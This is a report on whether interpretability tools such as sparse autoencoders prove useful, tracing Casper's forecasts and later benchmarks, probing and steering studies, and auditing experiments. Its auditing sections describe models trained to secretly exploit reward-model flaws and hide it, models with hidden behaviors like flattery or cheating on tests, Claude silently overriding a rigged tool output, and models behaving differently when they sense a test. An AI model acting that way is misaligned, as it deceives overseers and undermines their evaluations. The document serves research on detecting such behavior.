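Casper thought the study he placed barely in tier 4, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), might be the most impressive interpretability research to date. In it, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for ideas that strong human players did not yet have.

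Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on the most promising. The researchers paired that line of play with a worse one from the same tree. They then looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations that ranks the preferred line at least as high at every step:

minimize ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every step t

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of **v**'s entries. Keeping this sum small favors a direction that uses few neurons.

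Many such directions would be useless to a chess player, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they trained another AI system on positions that illustrated a direction and kept the direction only if the system then played such positions better. Random directions gave no such improvement. Then they kept only directions containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

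In the teaching experiment, four leading grandmasters first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the smallest gain a single puzzle.

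All four players improved, but the study can't show how much of that came from the concepts, because it compared each player with their own earlier score and practice alone might have helped. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players won more games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious and says the results "suggest an improvement".

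Casper's case for tier 4 was that the researchers had done something useful that might have been hard to do any other way. But players had long learned from chess programs by studying their games and their evaluations of positions. A fair baseline would be a group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concept directions. Casper had criticized Anthropic for leaving out this kind of comparison, so "barely" is generous by his own standard.

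### Why representation fine-tuning did not convince Casper

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, suggested representation fine-tuning to Casper as another candidate for tier 4. Potts, Wu and others had introduced the method in *ReFT* (2024). It does the same job as LoRA but edits the model's activations instead of its weights.

The idea came from an interpretability experiment called an interchange intervention. To test whether a few directions in an activation vector **h** encode a concept, researchers replace the part of **h** along those directions with the corresponding part of **s**, an activation vector from a different input:

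**h**′ = **h** + Rᵀ(R**s** − R**h**)

The rows of the matrix R are the directions. If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, the directions probably carry the concept. ReFT keeps the formula but replaces R**s** with values that the method learns:

**h**′ = **h** + Rᵀ(W**h** + **b** − R**h**)

Suppose **h** = (1, 2), R picks out the first coordinate, and W**h** + **b** equals 3. The edited vector is then (3, 2). Training adjusts R, W and **b** until the edits make the model give the right answers. ReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA and beat the best existing PEFT methods on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding.

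ReFT therefore had the comparison with baselines that Casper wanted, but he found the interpretability lacking. Although its form came from interpretability research, the method didn't depend on any specific insight into how a model works, and people can use the learned directions without knowing what they mean. Casper had made the same distinction in May about fine-tuning through SAE features. Still, an engineer who asks only whether the field produces anything useful might reasonably count ReFT in its favor.

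Atticus Geiger, whose earlier work supplied the intervention, said in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* that researchers had so far benchmarked the method only on standard fine-tuning. He expected it to be most valuable for precise steering. He also did not consider prediction and control the core idea of mechanistic interpretability, whereas Casper had listed both among the tasks that make an interpretation useful.

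### The eight tests of October

Casper's new forecast dropped the three easy tasks from May, kept the seven hard ones in revised form and added an eighth. An SAE now had to be competitive with suitable baselines on every task. Casper said his probabilities would have been much higher without that condition. He also agreed to count other ways of learning a dictionary of features, such as clustering.

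| Test | October | May | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that was present in the SAE's training data | 60% | 25% | Fine-tuning and machine unlearning |
| Finding new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% | – | Adversarial attack methods |
| Detecting anomalies from sparsity or reconstruction error | 20% | 15% | Statistical anomaly detection |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that was convincingly absent from the SAE's training data | 15% | 5% | Fine-tuning and machine unlearning |
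| Fine-tuning through sparse changes to SAE features | 15% | 20% | PEFT methods |
| Arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the tool | 15% | 5% | Fine-tuning and model editing |
| Latent adversarial attacks or training on SAE features | 10% | 10% | Other latent-space methods |
| Passive scoping: making the model robust against harmful behaviors absent from the SAE's training data | 10% | 20% | Compression methods |

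Most of Casper's new optimism concerned one task, fixing a known kind of harmful behavior. His probabilities for the seven shared tasks add up to 1.00 in May and 1.45 in October, and that task accounts for 0.35 of the 0.45 increase. His confidence in passive scoping halved. He thought all eight tasks might be possible in principle, but was less sure about arbitrary edits.

The May list concerned one paper from Anthropic, while the October list covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Casper wrote that he did not know enough about the three companies to distinguish between them, so each probability applied to all three. He planned to score only the next SAE paper from any of them, using the same rule as in May, which suggests that the rise from 25% to 60% reflects greater confidence. If the probabilities instead meant the chance that at least one company would succeed, the rise need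 not reflect any new confidence, because three independent attempts with a 25% chance each would produce at least one success about 58% of the time.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to making "the next paper" the test. He said his team would probably publish good results on any one of the eight tasks without waiting for more. Its next SAE paper might also be a negative result, a general scientific check on SAEs, a use not on the list, or one without baselines. Shah therefore thought the probabilities should total well under 100%, at least if the next paper came from Google DeepMind. He recommended forecasting what would happen by a particular date instead.

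Casper answered that the sum of 165% meant he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the tasks on average, which did not seem too crazy to him. He conceded that Shah had a good point, and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Another commenter thought Casper must have meant the next big, newsworthy paper, which would be more likely to cover several tasks and include baselines. That commenter still preferred a forecast with a date, because the next big paper could come at any time.

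Shah's objection matters because a paper that did one of the eight tasks superbly and nothing else would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, barely better than the −0.74 that Casper had called underperformance in May. If the tasks were independent, his probabilities would imply about a 13% chance that the next paper does none of them, a 35% chance that it does exactly one, and a 52% chance that it does two or more. Casper acknowledged that the tasks were not independent and called his score arguably flawed for that reason. But dependence changes only the spread of the results, not the expected number of tasks, which stays at 1.65. If Shah is right that laboratories publish one success at a time, hardly any paper will do two, and the probabilities should total not much more than 100%, rather than 165%.

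### From whether the tools work to whether they help

In 2023 Casper complained that interpretability tools were failing engineers. By October 2024 he thought they might soon become useful. He put the chance that SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task within a year higher than the 63% then shown on a forecasting market set up by Neel Nanda. This made him wonder whether he should have worried less about the tools failing and more about them succeeding. He wrote that, from a safety perspective, all the work would be "one big waste" unless the tools brought a net safety benefit.

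Casper saw some reason for hope. He expected useful tools to favor defenders, because removing an ability from a model should generally be much easier than adding one. SHIFT fits this expectation, since the researchers only had to find unwanted features and set them to zero, and there is no equally simple way to give a model knowledge it lacks. Casper also thought mechanistic methods had a place in testing AI systems for dangers.

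But the same experiment shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. The repair, which removed the gender features and retrained the Gemma classifier, raised its accuracy from 67.7% to 95.0%. Neither of the two candidates Casper considered for tier 4 was a safety tool. The chess study made expert players better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and ReFT makes adapting models more efficient. These are few examples, but they support Casper's view that useful interpretability could easily speed up AI development.

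One commenter accepted this risk, arguing that AI will become very capable anyway. The commenter thought the important thing was whether the first superintelligent system has the right goals, which is much harder to ensure without knowing what is going on inside it. This is a good argument for developing the tools if companies will use them to check a system's goals. Casper had very little confidence that the leading AI companies would use them only for good, and he expected outsiders to have trouble telling whether they did, given safety washing and how little the companies disclose. A company that used interpretability mainly to build stronger models could keep that work private and publish only the safety demonstrations.

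## How the tests have turned out since October 2024

Shah had good reasons to object to a forecast about the next SAE paper. A more informative measure is how SAEs have done on Casper's eight October tests, whoever used them. The verdicts here are not Casper's; this report follows his views only to October 2024. In the main published comparisons, SAEs have mostly lost to simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. SAEs have done better at finding problems nobody had thought to look for, but a method needing fewer resources has often worked for that too.

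### Detecting a known concept

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, reported how well SAEs performed on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the model's activations, so it may rely on accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less prone to this.

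The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data, and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

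The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Other groups got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely beat other methods, and did so mainly when many of the training labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls these results "substantially more negative" than those the team had released a few months earlier. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception,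 also found that linear probes detected it better than SAE probes. The exception was a study at Anthropic on biology-related misuse, in which SAEs had a slight advantage because they could pick up evidence scattered through a prompt. Kantamneni's team then showed that a more flexible kind of probe can usually pick up such evidence too.

### Steering and removing a known concept

Casper had complained that Anthropic never properly compared clamping with ordinary ways of changing a model's behavior. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of the SAEs' features, so each concept had an SAE feature that was supposed to match it.

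For steering, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer rated 0 on any point scores 0 overall, so a method gets no credit for forcing the concept into a nonsensical answer. The table gives averages over the four layers.

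| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a one-direction version of ReFT | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
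| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The SAE's detection score improves greatly when researchers use labeled examples to choose the feature, but only to about the level of a classifier that counts words. Its steering score doesn't improve at all. Wu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since several of them had developed ReFT and ReFT-r1 was their new entry, but that can't explain why SAEs did so much worse than prompting and LoRA. They partly excuse the SAEs' results by noting that an automated system had written the feature labels and tended to describe individual words instead of broader ideas.

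In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on that excuse. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that fire often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and clamped those features in Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the steering scores came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting.

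This shows that bad labels had hidden much of what SAE features can do, but not that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their new concepts. They took LoRA's score from the earlier experiment, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, probably because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have done better too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with the features and kept the ones with a clear match, whereas Casper's test of arbitrary edits starts with the edit. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research.

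The evidence on removing knowledge or behavior is more mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a negative result by Farrell and colleagues on unlearning in language models, and "signs of life" for unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images. The clearest win over baselines came from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) in its code. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rival method gave more control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities. But regular expressions are easy to recognize, and the DeepMind team considered the setting somewhat niche or contrived. Casper gave a 60% chance to removing a harmful behavior that was present in the SAE's training data. The regular-expression result is a step toward that but does not meet the test, because writing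 regular expressions is not harmful.

### Finding a problem nobody has named

SAEs had one success in the DeepMind experiment, which was to expose a flaw in the data before the probes were finished. The researchers looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The researchers then cleaned the data, which helped the linear probes too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without SAEs. One way to do this is to train a linear probe and read the texts that activate it most.

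Anthropic ran a more ambitious test in March 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to secretly aim for whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained Claude on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five without being trained to, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim and not just 47 habits.

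Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to find out what was wrong.

| Team | SAEs | Training data | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | No | No | Failed | More than 70 |

Only the three winning teams had the training data. Teams 1 and 2 also had SAEs, but team 3 won without them in a third of the time team 2 took. Team 3 got hints from the model by writing the opening words of its answers, and then searched the data.

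Team 1's speed is not comparable with the other teams' because Team 1 was the fastest person from a larger group. Anthropic had planned a single team with SAEs. One member, working from New York, found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes, before most of the Californian members were awake, so the organizers split the team in two, leaving that person as Team 1. That person had typed in a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected almost 200 of the most active features before finding one related to flaws in reward models.

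The researchers later found that the SAE was unnecessary for this step. They used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and needs no access to the model under investigation. One of the made-up documents ranked 20th, although only one document in 10,000 was made up. SAEs worked in some cases where search failed. The telltale features were active when the model put chocolate in a recipe, and also on the marker that opens its response, whereas searches using such examples of the behavior usually found nothing. But the researchers already knew the answer when they discovered this. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle help such audits, and that more blind trials are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

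For Casper's purposes, the game is only half a test, because the teams had to find the problem but not fix it. The SAEs' training data included the made-up documents, so the problem was the kind he gave a 60% chance.

### Larger audits with AI investigators

Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. The agent audited 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times with each tool and ended each audit by making ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

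With chat alone, the agent included the right answer among its guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool, so it used only the target model's inputs and outputs. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

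SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed skepticism of AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. On one such model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which pointed it toward features about regulation and AI governance. With the best black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The agent may be partly at fault. One hidden behavior was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The SAE revealed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues used SAEs that the company Goodfire had released for the ordinary Llama model, so the SAEs had not been trained on the altered models. That makes the benchmark closer to Casper's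 harder test, in which the harmful behavior is absent from the SAE's training data.

### A rival to SAEs, and the importance of training data

Anthropic's newest tool for this job replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first reads an activation vector **h** and writes a short description z. The second reads only z and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the following error small on average:

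‖**h** − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. The description must contain enough information to rebuild the activation, much as an SAE's active features do, but a person can read the description directly. The method has no dictionary of features, so its results don't count as successes for SAEs, even under the broad definition Casper accepted in October.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes audits of the model from the 2025 game by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers trained both the new tool and an SAE on generic text, without the made-up documents. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, such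 as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected those habits. When the auditor could search only the collection that contained the made-up documents, it did well with search alone, and the new tool added nothing. When it could also search data from later stages of training, it mostly looked there, and the new tool raised its success rate.

An earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already suggested why SAEs failed here. AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the altered model but failed with one trained on text without them. This supports Casper's decision to split the task in two and give much lower odds (15%) to problems absent from the SAE's training data. The comparison with the new tool is not entirely even, because both halves of the tool began as copies of the altered model and so had in effect already been trained on the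 documents, while the SAE was trained from scratch.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Casper's tests of anomaly detection and passive scoping both depend on SAEs reconstructing unusual activations poorly. Smith and colleagues measured something close to this when they trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. With an SAE further trained on chat data, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039.

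That fits the idea that SAEs lose more of what matters when the input is strange, but the probe may have learned a direction that generalizes less well. The experiment also did not compare reconstruction error with other ways of detecting anomalies, or check whether the information an SAE loses includes harmful abilities.

### Is usefulness the right test?

DeepMind's team responded to these results by giving SAE research a lower priority. Its members suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. Nanda, who runs the team, said he had changed his mind because SAEs had failed on a number of practical tasks, had technical defects such as missing features, and had succeeded only in a few narrow cases. He thought most of their good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Once researchers know which concept they want, a simpler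 method trained on labeled examples will probably work better.

Samuel Marks, who led the auditing game and the earlier work on SHIFT, thought the probing experiments were a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield better probes, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Marks would rather test interpretability where researchers can't obtain examples that separate the good behavior from the bad, as in the SHIFT experiment, whose training data included no male nurses. One reader doubted that such cases would be common, since researchers could put the effort into collecting better data instead. Marks also thought the successes of semantic search and linear probes should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, not only in SAEs.

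Researchers can validate an interpretation without putting it to immediate use. They can check whether it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, as Jørgensen and Hansen did when they clamped a feature to test its label. They can also compare it with known facts or see whether independent methods agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did all of these. For example, they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, and their tool then reported no more, and often less, suspicion in Claude that it was being tested. These checks test whether a description is true, which a usefulness test can miss, since ReFT works well without anyone knowing what its directions mean. Smith and colleagues admit that practical tasks are hard to learn from, because one failure may only mean that the task didn't suit the tool. That is a good reason not to abandon SAEs over a single benchmark,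 but a weaker one when they have lost in probing, steering and auditing. A developer choosing a tool today also still needs to know which one works best.

Two forecasting markets covered the same topic. Mowshowitz's market, on whether at least eight of Casper's ten May tasks would happen within a year, resolved NO in June 2025. That result is weak evidence about SAEs, because Anthropic had done three of the tasks at the start, and the market would still have resolved NO if researchers had managed four of the seven harder ones. Nanda's market, on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task, was a more informative test, though the regular-expression result shows how much the answer depends on what counts as practical.

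### Audits before release, and net safety benefit

Anthropic has used its interpretability tools on models before releasing them. With Claude Opus 4.6, it investigated why the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The natural language tool's output suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. SAE features had a supporting role in this audit, as a check on that hypothesis. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, and found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the calculator ran.

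The same tool helped with a more practical fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. Finding such data makes a model both more reliable and a better product, so it is hard to count as a gain for safety over capability.

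The best candidate for a real safety benefit is detecting when a model recognizes a test, because it may behave better as a result. Anthropic reports that its tool found signs of this awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, though Claude never mentioned being tested, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A developer who knew this could place less trust in a good test result. But the percentages are not calibrated, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes, or simply asking the model, might reveal the same thing. The tool's output also includes made-up details, and running it over every word of a long conversation takes too much computation.

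None of these studies reaches Casper's top tier. They measure whether a tool finds a concept, changes an answer or exposes a planted flaw. To show a net safety benefit, a company would also have to show that it acted on the tool's findings, that doing so reduced the danger, and that the reduction outweighed any capability gains from the same tool.
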